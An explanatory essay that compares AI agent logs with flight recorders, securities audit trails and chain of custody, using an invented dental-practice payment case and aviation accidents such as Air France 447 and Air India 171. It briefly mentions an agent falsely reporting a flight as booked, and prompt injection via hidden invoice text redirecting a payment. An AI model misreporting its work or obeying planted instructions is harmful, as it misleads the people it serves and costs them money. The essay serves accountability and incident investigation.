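# Flight recorders, trade audit trails and chain of custody as precedents for AI agent logs

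## Why do failures of AI agents need a record?

An agent log is the stored record of what an AI agent received, produced and did. Developers keep these logs mainly to find and fix faults. But agents now place orders, send messages and pass work to agents at other companies. When something goes wrong, the log becomes evidence for people who had no part in writing it, such as investigators, regulators or customers who have lost money. Aviation, securities markets and criminal courts faced a similar need long before AI agents existed, and each developed a way of keeping records that outsiders can rely on. Their methods differ because they set out to establish different things.

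### How a task passes from agent to agent

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions. The model receives an instruction and produces a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a file, send a message or use an outside service. Software around the model carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model then produces its next request, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer.

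The surrounding software is called the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it as the system that processes inputs, manages tool calls and returns results. The harness usually also writes the log, so a log holds only what the harness's programmers chose to keep. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and sets its permissions.

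The transcript is the part of the log that records the run in order: the instructions, the reasoning text the model writes before it acts, the tool calls and their results. Even a complete transcript can be misleading. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its run by saying the flight is booked when the airline's database has no reservation.

Agents can also hand work to each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts and writes a task description for each subagent it creates. In early versions, these descriptions were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. When users complained that the system missed obvious information, the engineers could not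 tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or broken tools. They found out only after they added tracing, which records each run step by step.

Investigators cannot rely on running an AI agent's task again to see how it failed. Anthropic notes that agents vary from run to run even with identical prompts, whereas a conventional program given the same input will usually fail the same way twice. The record made at the time may therefore be the only evidence of what happened.

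All of that took place inside one company. In an agent chain, one agent hands part of a task to the next, which may belong to another firm. *RAILS* (2026) explains that Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to find one another and coordinate, lets an agent that has accepted a job delegate part of it to another, which may delegate again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that long chains are hazardous because today's models carry out any request that does not trip a safety rule. A small misunderstanding near the start can therefore pass through many agents, each acting as "an unthinking router".

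### A payment to the wrong account

In an invented case, the manager of a dental practice instructs its purchasing agent to buy a particular model of steriliser from the usual supplier for no more than £4,000. The purchasing agent passes the job to a sourcing agent at a procurement firm, which finds the machine at £3,800 and orders it. The sourcing agent passes the invoice to an invoice agent at a bookkeeping firm. The invoice agent takes the bank details from the invoice and instructs a payment agent at a payments company, which sends the money. A message goes back up the chain confirming that the machine has been ordered and paid for. Two weeks later, the supplier asks for its £3,800. The money went to a stranger's account, which is now empty.

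The four operators each open their own log. The practice's log contains the manager's instruction and the message that all was well. The procurement firm's contains the order, the supplier's name and the text of its handover ("please settle the attached invoice"), but its harness did not keep attachments. The bookkeeping firm's harness kept the invoice agent's output but discarded its input, so the wrong account number appears in the log with no trace of its source. The payments company's log contains a valid instruction from a known client to pay an ordinary amount to an existing account, and neither the practice nor its manager appears in it.

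These logs are all accurate, but even together they leave several explanations open. A fraudster may have sent the procurement firm a forged invoice. The sourcing agent may have attached an old invoice from another seller. The invoice agent may have garbled the number. Or the genuine invoice may have contained hidden text telling any agent that read it to pay a different account, which is called prompt injection. Each explanation has a different culprit and needs a different repair. The document that the invoice agent read would show which one is right, but nobody kept it.

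Measurements on real agent systems suggest that records often lack the information needed to explain a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures from an earlier test collection that stored only what agents produced. They judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably work out what had gone wrong. They then collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, this time including the inputs, and tested whether an automatic method could identify the agent at fault and the exact step. With the full record, it named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it did so 54% and 17% of the time. Even when the method could re-run the system from a suspect step, it named the right step only 33% of the time.

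Newer models may score higher on all of these measures, and the method could see the correct answer to the original task, which investigators seldom can. The drop from full to partial logs is more informative than the scores themselves. Even with full logs, the human experts who first labelled the failures agreed well but far from perfectly, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance.

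Fault is hard to assign partly because it depends on what "at fault" means. Chen and colleagues place the failure at the point where it became inevitable, so if a later agent was responsible for catching the error and missed it, that agent is at fault. In the steriliser case, if the payments company had undertaken to compare the payee's name with the account, the decisive failure is the payments company's, even if the invoice agent garbled the number. A list of actions alone can't settle this, so the record also has to show who had which duty.

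### Cause, blame and belief

The people in the dental case want three things from the logs. The procurement firm wants to know why the payment went astray so that it can prevent a repeat. The practice wants its money back, so it wants to know whether someone broke a rule, and who. All of them want to know whether they can trust the logs, since the firms under suspicion wrote them and still hold them.

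Finding the cause of a failure requires the widest range of information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, standing instructions, the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors, where the agent misreads or misjudges something. A garbled digit would be a cognitive error, while hidden text in an invoice would be a contextual factor, perhaps along with a system factor if the harness had no filter for it. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Public incident databases rarely contain this information, because reporting is voluntary and companies consider much of it sensitive.

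Deciding whether someone broke a rule can take much less information, but it has to be the right information. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". Checking a log against such a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is not enough to tell. The paper proves that if a field the rule depends on is missing from every relevant entry, the result is always the third, however many other events the log contains. Suppose the practice requires its manager to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. If none of the four harnesses records approvals, nobody can tell from the logs whether that rule was followed.

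Recording who was behind an action is harder still. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, Agent A gives a task to Agent B, which uses an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows Agent B's request but not that Agent A started the task. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many of the "allow this app to access your account" screens on the web, handles a single handover well, because the service that receives a request can check what the user granted. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no system in production can prove which person authorised an action at the third or fourth handover. That claim is hard to verify because it covers every system in production, but a survey is consistent with it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents'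 actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

The other two purposes of a record depend on people believing it. If the bookkeeping firm can edit its log after the supplier complains, the log is of little use to anyone else, whatever fields it has. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records in a way that would reveal tampering. Even a log that nobody has altered can contain a false statement, such as a message that a flight is booked when it is not.

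### Three precedents

Aviation's flight recorders are the precedent for keeping records to find the causes of failures. The crash-protected flight data recorder stores measurements of an aircraft's state and controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores sound from the cockpit and its radio channels. Investigators use them to learn why an aircraft crashed and how to prevent another crash, and international rules keep that work separate from assigning blame.

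The precedent for investigating broken rules is the securities markets' audit trail, a time-ordered record from which a regulator can reconstruct who did what. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail combines orders, routes and trades in listed shares and options in one database, so regulators can follow an order from one firm to another.

The chain of custody used in criminal courts is the precedent for making a record believable. It is the documented history of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. A prosecutor who offers a bag of powder or a copied hard disk uses that history to show that it is the item the police seized and that nobody has swapped or altered it since.

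### What a hash is

A numbered seal helps protect a bag of powder. A hash gives digital records some of the same protection. It is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change.

A toy fingerprint can be calculated by multiplying each digit of a number by its position, adding up the results and keeping the last two digits of the total. For the account number 40718263, the products are 4, 0, 21, 4, 40, 12, 42 and 24, which add up to 147, so the fingerprint is 47. Changing the final 3 to an 8 makes the total 187 and the fingerprint 87. Swapping the 2 and the 6 instead makes the total 143 and the fingerprint 43. Anyone who wrote down 47 at the time can detect either change later.

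A forger could quickly defeat the toy hash function because it has only a hundred possible fingerprints. For example, 21718263 also gives 47. Real hash functions are designed to prevent this. SHA-256, a common one, turns an input of practically any length into 64 characters, and nobody has found two inputs that give the same result. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the fingerprint from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

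In the dental case, suppose the bookkeeping firm did not want to store clients' invoices but its harness had stored a hash of each one. The supplier could then produce the file it sent. If its hash matched the stored one, the invoice agent had received that file, which would rule out a forged or mixed-up invoice. If the hashes differed, the agent had received something else, though the stored hash would not reveal what. *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft log format posted with the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, uses hashes of inputs and outputs in this way to protect privacy. A hash offers no protection if the same person can rewrite both the log and the stored hash, so a copy of the hash has to be kept where that person cannot change it.

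### Early proposals for a machine's "black box"

The proposal to fit intelligent machines with flight recorders predates today's AI agents. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should carry an equivalent of the flight recorder to record sensor readings and relevant internal states. In a blog post about the paper, *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2017) thought it impossible to investigate a robot accident properly without one. From the start, the proposal combined purposes that aviation keeps separate. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends the same box both for determining accountability and for preventing a repeat accident.

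*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, published by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, extended the idea beyond robots. Its authors included Winfield, Jirotka and Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The paper proposed black-box audit trails for highly automated systems, alongside risk assessments before use and checks that systems obey local rules. "When things go wrong right now, you get a lot of shoulder shrugs," Gregory Falco told Stanford HAI in *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021). The paper relied on insurers, courts and customers to press companies into adopting the scheme, and did not call for government mandates. It also warned that people have to interpret a recorder's data together with witness testimony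 and forensic evidence, and that robotics had neither a standard recorder nor an agency to do that work.

A year later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a first draft of a standard closely modelled on aircraft recorders. Data flow only from robot to recorder, so that recording cannot disturb the robot. When storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Each record ends with a checksum, a non-cryptographic hash that can reveal accidental damage but would not stop a determined forger. The field for the robot's decisions and the reasons for them is optional, while the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot are required. One contact is enough for a single machine with a single owner, but the steriliser payment passed through agents run by four separate operators.

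## What can a flight recorder establish?

Winfield and colleagues based their proposed robot recorder's one-way data feed and overwriting memory on aircraft recorders. Aviation adopted those features slowly, usually after a crash that investigators could not fully explain. Some later crashes exposed gaps in the recordings. The recordings from the 2025 Air India crash survived, but people still disagree about what happened in the cockpit.

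### The Comet crashes and David Warren's recorder

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. On 2 May 1953 one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. Another fell into the sea off Elba on 10 January 1954, killing 35. The captain's last radio message, a routine one to another airliner, broke off mid-sentence. BOAC, the British airline that flew both, grounded its Comets and modified them to guard against every cause its engineers thought plausible, especially fire. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet crashed near Naples with 21 people on board.

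Engineers at Farnborough found the cause of the Elba crash without any recording. They put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside, as a series of flights would, until the metal tore. Repeated pressurisation had weakened the skin around the cabin openings, and the wreckage the Royal Navy raised off Elba showed the same kind of failure. The method depended on having an identical aircraft to destroy, and investigators have no equivalent for an AI agent that behaves differently on each run.

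David Warren, a fuel chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, took part in Australian discussions of the Comet airliner crashes. He reasoned that a crew might have seen or said something useful in the last moments, and he remembered a pocket-sized wire recorder from a trade fair. In a 1954 memorandum, he proposed that airliners carry a recorder in the cockpit. By 1957 he had a working prototype, which stored four hours of speech and instrument readings on steel wire. Australian officials showed little interest, and pilots objected to being spied on in the cockpit. The idea gained its first strong backers in Britain after a visiting British official saw the device in 1958.

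A Fokker Friendship crashed into the sea near Mackay, Queensland, on 10 June 1960, killing 29 people. The inquiry could not find the cause and recommended flight recorders. Australia then became the first country to require voice recorders in airliners.

The United States had started with instrument readings. From July 1958 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, required airliners that flew above 25,000 feet to record altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time. Styluses scratched the readings onto metal foil. American voice recorders followed in 1966 and originally held 30 minutes of sound, according to the current regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026).

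### What the recorders store

US rules now require airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 measurements, or parameters. These cover the aircraft's path and attitude, its engines, its autopilot, its warnings and its controls. For the main flight controls, the recorder must store the positions of both the pilot's control and the surface it moves, because a crash can begin with either.

Two Boeing 737 crashes showed why investigators need records of both the pilot's commands and the aircraft's response. One aircraft rolled over and hit the ground at Colorado Springs in 1991, and another did the same near Pittsburgh in 1994. The crashes killed 157 people in total. Neither flight recorder stored the position of the rudder or its pedals. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) needed more than four years to conclude that the Pittsburgh aircraft's rudder had probably moved the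 opposite way to the pilot's command because a valve had jammed. In 1997, while that investigation was still open, the FAA adopted a longer list of data that recorders must store.

A digital recorder takes readings at intervals, and US rules require shorter intervals for quantities that can change faster. They call for eight readings a second for vertical acceleration and one each for altitude and airspeed. Investigators can time an event only as closely as the interval allows, and the recorder may miss a brief event between two readings. The data recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours of operation.

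The voice recorder has four channels. Two record what each pilot says and hears through a headset, one serves other crew positions or the cabin address system, and one records a cockpit microphone, usually on the overhead panel between the pilots. Separate channels help investigators tell who spoke and keep voices audible when a loud alarm is sounding.

Words are only part of what the cockpit microphone picks up. As the FAA explains, investigators can work out engine speed from the pitch of the noise, and can identify stall warnings, the movement of the landing gear and the click of a switch. The conversation bears on workload, fatigue and what the pilots believed was happening, which no instrument measures. (An AI agent's reasoning text is the nearest counterpart, with differences that matter.)

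Investigators then have to line up the audio and data recordings. The data recorder must log each time a pilot presses the button to transmit by radio. The same transmissions appear in the audio, so investigators can match the two and see how the aircraft was moving during each remark.

### Why the memory survives

Only the part of a flight recorder that holds the memory has to survive a crash, and standards bodies based its tests on the ways crashes damage recorders. The unit must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds. Because wreckage can pierce as well as crush, it must also withstand a 500-pound weight dropped ten feet onto it with a steel pin at the point of contact. It must survive an hour at 1,100°C, to simulate burning fuel, and ten hours at 260°C, to simulate smouldering debris. It must also withstand the pressure at 20,000 feet underwater, which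 is deeper than most of the ocean floor.

A beacon on the recorder emits sound pulses when water touches it, and searchers have to come within a few kilometres to hear them. For decades its battery had to last 30 days, but it must now last 90.

A second copy also protects the record. The Boeing 787 carries two recorders, one near the nose and one near the tail, and each stores both flight data and cockpit sound. After the Air India crash, the rear recorder was too badly damaged to download in the usual way, but investigators obtained the data from the forward one.

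Recorders run on the aircraft's electricity, so a failure that stops the generators can also stop the recording. Swissair 111 caught fire in September 1998, and its recorders stopped about six minutes before it hit the sea off Nova Scotia. For aircraft built from April 2010, the FAA has required a separate power supply that runs the voice recorder and the cockpit microphone for about ten minutes after other power fails. That supply does not have to run the data recorder.

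Both recorders overwrite their oldest data when their memory is full, a practice that dates from early machines, which used a loop of tape. This works well for a crash, which cuts the power and leaves the last part of the recording intact. After a lesser incident, the aircraft lands safely with its power on and the voice recorder keeps recording, so the crew or a mechanic has to switch it off before it overwrites the incident.

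### What the recorders settled about Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disappeared over the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. The crew sent no distress call. In its last minutes, the aircraft automatically sent the airline 24 maintenance messages, several of which pointed to conflicting airspeed readings. Airliners measure their speed through forward-facing tubes called pitot probes, which ice crystals can block at high altitude.

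The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, also had floating debris. In 2009 it concluded from the way the debris had crumpled that the aircraft had hit the water in one piece, roughly level and falling fast. This was evidence against two suggested causes, a bomb and a break-up in the storm. But the BEA could not explain how blocked probes had brought down an intact airliner. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and continued their flights.

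Searchers never heard the beacons. An underwater vehicle found the wreck on 2 April 2011, about 3,900 metres down, and a salvage ship raised both memories in early May. Both were readable after 23 months on the seabed.

The flight data supplied the missing explanation of how the aircraft crashed. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected as the speed readings diverged. The pilot at the controls pulled his stick back, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, losing speed until the wings stalled, meaning they met the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The engines were working and the aircraft responded to the controls. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. The pilot kept the nose up for most of the fall, and the aircraft hit the sea at almost 11,000 feet a minute.

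The data also showed that the stall warning could mislead the pilots. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated readings from the sensors that measure the wings' angle to the air as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted.

The investigators needed the voice recording to learn what the pilots thought was happening. The pilots noticed almost at once that they had lost their speed indications, but none of them mentioned the stall warning, which at one stage sounded continuously for 54 seconds. They disagreed about whether they were climbing or descending. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to work out the situation from the instruments and his colleagues' remarks. Less than a minute before impact, the pilot flying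 told the others that he had been pulling back for some time, and the captain told him not to climb.

The BEA's final report, in July 2012, concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling, but it was more tentative about why. The data recorder stored the speed shown on the captain's side, on the left, but the pilot flying sat on the right, so nobody can be sure what speed he saw. The recorder also didn't store the position of the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display that may have been prompting him to raise the nose. Investigators therefore had a full record of his actions but not of the information he was acting on. The dental payment case has the same gap, because the bookkeeping firm kept what its agent produced but threw away what the agent had read.

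The BEA asked regulators to require recording of both pilots' displays and of the guidance bars. It also asked for a camera that would capture the whole instrument panel.

### Audio that the recorder erased

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the cockpit voice recorder in time to preserve the audio. The recorder kept only the latest two hours, and it had recorded over the whole flight by the time technicians downloaded it. The NTSB lost its direct evidence of how the pilots had communicated through the noise after the cockpit door burst open.

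The loss hardly affected the search for the cause. The NTSB found from the panel, and from a photograph taken in the factory, that four bolts were missing. Workers had opened the panel during a repair months earlier, and Boeing could produce no record of who had removed the bolts or failed to put them back. In its 2026 rule, the FAA calls cockpit recorders "the only means available to account for aircraft movement and flight crew actions". That is roughly true of what happens in flight, but many causes originate in a factory or a maintenance shed, and finding them depends on manufacturing and maintenance records.

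Overwritten voice recordings had been a problem for the NTSB for years. In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus lined up to land on a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway, came down to about 100 feet and passed over two waiting airliners before climbing away. The airline's managers did not realize how serious this was until the audio had been overwritten, and the NTSB learned of the incident 46 hours after it happened. Investigators could see what the aircraft did but had no direct evidence of how the crew made its decisions. The NTSB recommended 25-hour voice recorders the following year. The FAA lists 17 events between 2002 and 2018 in which the recorder overwrote relevant audio. In January 2024 the NTSB counted at least 14 more since its recommendation.

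By then, Europe already required 25 hours of recording on heavy aircraft built since January 2021, in line with a 2016 international standard. The FAA proposed the same duration in December 2023, a month before the Alaska flight. Congress then passed a law that set its own deadlines for airliners, including one for refitting those already in service. The FAA issued its final rule on 2 February 2026, and it covers smaller aircraft than the European rule does.

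| Aircraft that must carry a 25-hour voice recorder | Applies to |
|---|---|
| US airline aircraft, and airliner types with 30 or more seats | Those built from 16 May 2025 |
| Other aircraft that already need a voice recorder, with 29 seats or fewer, weighing 59,525 lb (27,000 kg) or more at take-off | Those built from 2 February 2027 |
| Other aircraft that already need a voice recorder, below that weight | Those built from 2 February 2029 |
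| Existing US airline aircraft and airliner types with 30 or more seats, including cargo versions | The fleet in service, by 16 May 2030 |

The 2024 law imposes the 2030 duty, and the FAA's rule has no equivalent. In August 2026 the FAA reminded airlines in *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* that the law binds them without further rulemaking.

For new aircraft, the FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a 2-hour one, and that the total cost over 20 years is $69.7 million, discounted at 7% a year. It had too little data to estimate how many accidents the longer recordings would prevent, so it calculated how many deaths the rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. The US transport department values a life at $13.7 million, which puts the number at about five over those 20 years.

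Refitting costs more because the owner has to buy a whole recorder, at around $25,000. The FAA estimated that refitting the 23,273 existing aircraft that need one would cost about $582 million, which was one of its reasons for leaving a refit out of the rule. The NTSB counted 13,500 aircraft, and the recorder maker L3Harris counted 8,243. The counts differ mostly in whether they include small business jets, cargo aircraft and other private flights. Congress required less than a refit of the whole fleet. At the FAA's price, equipping the 7,809 aircraft it counts in US airline service would cost roughly $195 million before labour, and less if some already have the longer recorder.

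Unions representing pilots objected that longer recordings would be easier to misuse and could lead to disciplinary or criminal action against crews. One of them, the Teamsters, also feared that pilots would speak less openly in the cockpit. Three individual commenters on the proposal worried that investigators would obtain conversations from earlier, unrelated flights. In response, the FAA cited the legal limits on its own use of the recordings.

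A 25-hour recorder can still overwrite the audio of an incident before investigators hear about it. The recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power, so an airliner that flies ten or twelve hours a day fills the memory in two or three days. The Air Canada audio might have survived its 46-hour delay on such a recorder. In September 2013 a crew lost control of an aircraft's pitch during take-off at Austin, Texas, and investigators learned of it four days later. On a busy aircraft, a 25-hour recorder would have overwritten that audio by then. Audio survives a delay that long only if someone recognises the incident and stops the recorder.

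The FAA expects about 28,000 aircraft to carry recorders over the next three years, and it receives information from them in an investigation about 75 times a year. Almost everything recorded is lost before anyone listens to it.

### Four missing minutes at Muan

Both recorders on Jeju Air flight 2216 stopped at 08:58:50 on 29 December 2024, as the Boeing 737-800 approached Muan in South Korea. The crew declared an emergency six seconds later, reporting a bird strike. At 09:02:57, after landing on its belly, the aircraft ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board.

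South Korean investigators had no cockpit audio or flight data for the last four minutes and seven seconds, when the pilots gave up their first approach, turned back and landed with the wheels up. Both recorders stopped at the same moment, which suggests a loss of electrical power. Boeing delivered the aircraft in 2009, just before the United States began requiring backup power. With backup power, the voice recorder would probably have kept running, though the data recorder might still have stopped.

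Investigators had to reconstruct the end of the flight from radio calls, airport cameras and the wreckage. Feathers and blood in both engines confirmed the bird strike. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing a source close to the inquiry, that the evidence indicated that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine. That evidence included the voice recording from before the gap, computer data and an engine switch found in the wreckage. Victims' families objected, and the investigators cancelled a planned briefing. Wreckage can show a switch's final position, but it is much weaker evidence of what the pilots knew when they moved the switch.

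### Air India 171 and the fuel switches

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The recordings were nearly as complete as investigators could hope for. According to FLYING's *Air India Crash Investigation Focuses on Fuel Switches*, investigators had more than 49 hours of flight data and two hours of cockpit audio.

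India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published its preliminary findings a month later. According to FlightGlobal's report on them, the aircraft reached 180 knots three seconds after lift-off. The two engine fuel switches then moved from "run" to "cutoff", about one second apart, and both engines lost power. The first switch returned to "run" about ten seconds after it had moved to "cutoff", and the second followed four seconds later. The engines began to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover. The recording ended 32 seconds after lift-off.

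The recorder's data are better evidence than the wreckage on some points. Searchers found the thrust levers at idle, as if someone had pulled them back. The recorder showed them at take-off thrust until impact, so the crash must have moved them.

The recorder stored the state of the fuel switches, but not what caused it to change. A person could have moved them, deliberately or by mistake. A worn or badly fitted lock could have let them slip. An electrical fault could have cut the fuel or produced a false signal. The one-second gap between the two switches has led some former investigators to suspect a deliberate act, since a person would naturally move one after the other. But if the recorder read both switches at the same instant, once a second, movements logged one second apart could have happened anywhere from almost no time to nearly two seconds apart.

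The voice recording suggests that someone cut off the fuel but does not establish who. One pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The question is good evidence that the first pilot believed his colleague had moved the switches, but it does not prove that he had, and the denial could be honest or false. The preliminary report did not identify the speakers. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that the recording indicated the captain had cut the fuel, citing people familiar with American officials' early assessment (Cyprus Mail, *Air India CEO noted preliminary report found no mechanical or maintenance faults*, 2025). The captain's father has asked India's Supreme Court for a separate, independent investigation.

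Mechanical causes have since come to look somewhat less likely. Each switch has a spring-loaded lock, so a pilot must pull the switch out before moving it. The FAA had warned in 2018 that some Boeing 737s carried similar switches with the lock disengaged, but Air India had not carried out the inspections because they were optional. In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that tests had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism from the crashed aircraft (*Air India Crash*, 2026). Inspection of the whole thrust control module, which contains the switches, was still under way in Seattle. A sound lock makes an accidental slip less likely, but it is little evidence against a fault in the wiring behind the switch.

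The pilots' side has concentrated on the electrical system. On 30 November 2026 the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the AAIB to examine a serious electrical failure on the same aircraft in January 2022. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* quotes the federation as saying that it was not claiming the incident had caused the crash. Even 49 hours of recorded data go back only a few days, and the federation wants the aircraft's whole technical history.

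The AAIB has also gone beyond the recorders. In July 2026 it told the Supreme Court that it had transcribed the audio and carried out a psychological autopsy, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026). A psychological autopsy tries to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind, typically from medical records and interviews with people who knew them. On 18 November the government's lawyer told the court that the investigation was almost finished. No date had been set for the final report by the start of December, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

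### Whether to put a camera in the cockpit

A video recording might have shown whether someone moved the switches by hand on the Air India flight. Willie Walsh, head of the airline association IATA, said in July 2025 that video could well have helped the investigators.

On 31 October 1999 EgyptAir flight 990 dived into the Atlantic off Massachusetts, killing 217 people. The recorded data showed the controls pushing the nose down and the engine switches moving to cutoff. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but it could not determine his reason for making them. Egyptian investigators blamed a mechanical failure in the tail. The NTSB recommended cockpit image recorders in 2000, partly because of this crash, and again in 2015, but the FAA has never required them on airliners.

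The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, argues that the existing recorders give investigators enough to find causes, and that money for cockpit cameras would be better spent on more and better flight data. Pilots also fear that footage would leak, which would be even more painful for a dead crew's families than a transcript of their last words. Recording more of the displays and controls as data would have closed the gap in the Air France evidence without filming anyone, but it would not show who moved a switch.

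International standards have moved partway towards the NTSB's position. They require heavy aircraft to record what the displays show and how the crew operate the switches, if the manufacturer applied for approval of the type in 2023 or later. Manufacturers can do this with cameras, and the guidance allows them to keep the pilots' heads and shoulders out of the picture. The footage could show a hand on a fuel switch and perhaps whose hand it was, but investigators would still have to infer why the pilot moved the switch. The requirement does not cover older designs, so airlines can keep flying aircraft like the 787 without cameras.

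## Who may use cockpit recordings?

Pilots worried about leaks from voice recorders long before they worried about leaks from cockpit cameras. Governments responded with rules that give safety investigators the whole recording and almost everyone else very little of it. People suing over a crash are the hard case because, like the dental practice that lost its £3,800, they want evidence of who failed in a duty, and the cockpit recording may be the best there is.

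### Prevention and blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets the common rules for accident investigations. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex defines a cause as an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident, and states that naming a cause does not imply fault. The BEA could therefore report that the Air France pilot held the nose up without ruling on whether he was negligent.

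The annex dates from 1951. ICAO added the objective, along with privileged status for certain records, in 1975. In 1994 it added a provision that investigations should be separate from any proceedings about blame.

Separate safety and criminal investigations may cover the same crash. French magistrates ran a criminal investigation into the loss of Air France 447 alongside the BEA's safety investigation, and Air France and Airbus went on trial for manslaughter in 2022. Both investigations may need the same recorder, so the annex suggests that a court official carry the recording to the laboratory, which lets the court keep custody while the safety investigators obtain their data.

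ICAO reported in March 2026 that governments had ended some safety investigations early or handed them over entirely to other organisations, so the safety reports came late or not at all. It linked its concern to recent accidents in which people suspected an attack. Its Council approved new guidance on conflicts of interest and clarified that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. The changes apply from November 2028.

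### The balancing test

Annex 13 tells the country running an investigation not to release certain records for any other purpose. The list includes cockpit voice and image recordings, their transcripts, witness statements to investigators, medical information, air traffic control recordings and the investigators' analysis. It mainly protects what people said and what investigators thought, and does not include measurements from the flight data recorder.

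A country can make an exception through what ICAO calls a balancing test. It designates a "competent authority", often a court, to decide whether the value of releasing the record outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation or future ones. If someone wants the record for a trial or a disciplinary case, the authority must first find that nobody can settle an important disputed fact without it. Suppose a passenger's family claims that the crew ignored a warning. If the flight data show when the warning sounded and that no one touched the controls, the request may fail at this step. If the dispute is over whether the pilots heard the warning, the authority goes on to weigh the harm.

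The benefit and harm of using a recording in court are hard to compare. The benefit is a fairer result in one identifiable trial, while the harm depends on how pilots and witnesses will behave in future, which the authority can only guess. ICAO recommends that the authority record its reasons so that later decisions can refer to them, according to SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety reference site.

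According to ICAO (2017), the protection covers the entire voice recording, starts when the accident happens and continues after the final report. However, countries may depart from the annex if they notify ICAO, so a pilot's protection depends on national law. *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings*, by the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), points out that no international standard protects a recording that someone makes in the cockpit on a phone. ICAO only recommends that countries consider whether other records need the same treatment.

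### What American law keeps out of a trial

After an accident in the United States, the airline must preserve the recorders until the NTSB takes custody. NTSB specialists then download the audio and prepare a transcript with a small group that usually includes people from the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the FAA. NTSB rules keep lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. Under the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019), employees who release a recording's contents without permission face discipline. An older edition, the NTSB's *CVR Handbook*, gives the same protection to any audio recorded on board, even by a passenger's camcorder, so it also covers phone recordings.

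Section 1114(c) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio. The NTSB must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. Congress extended these rules to cockpit video in 2000.

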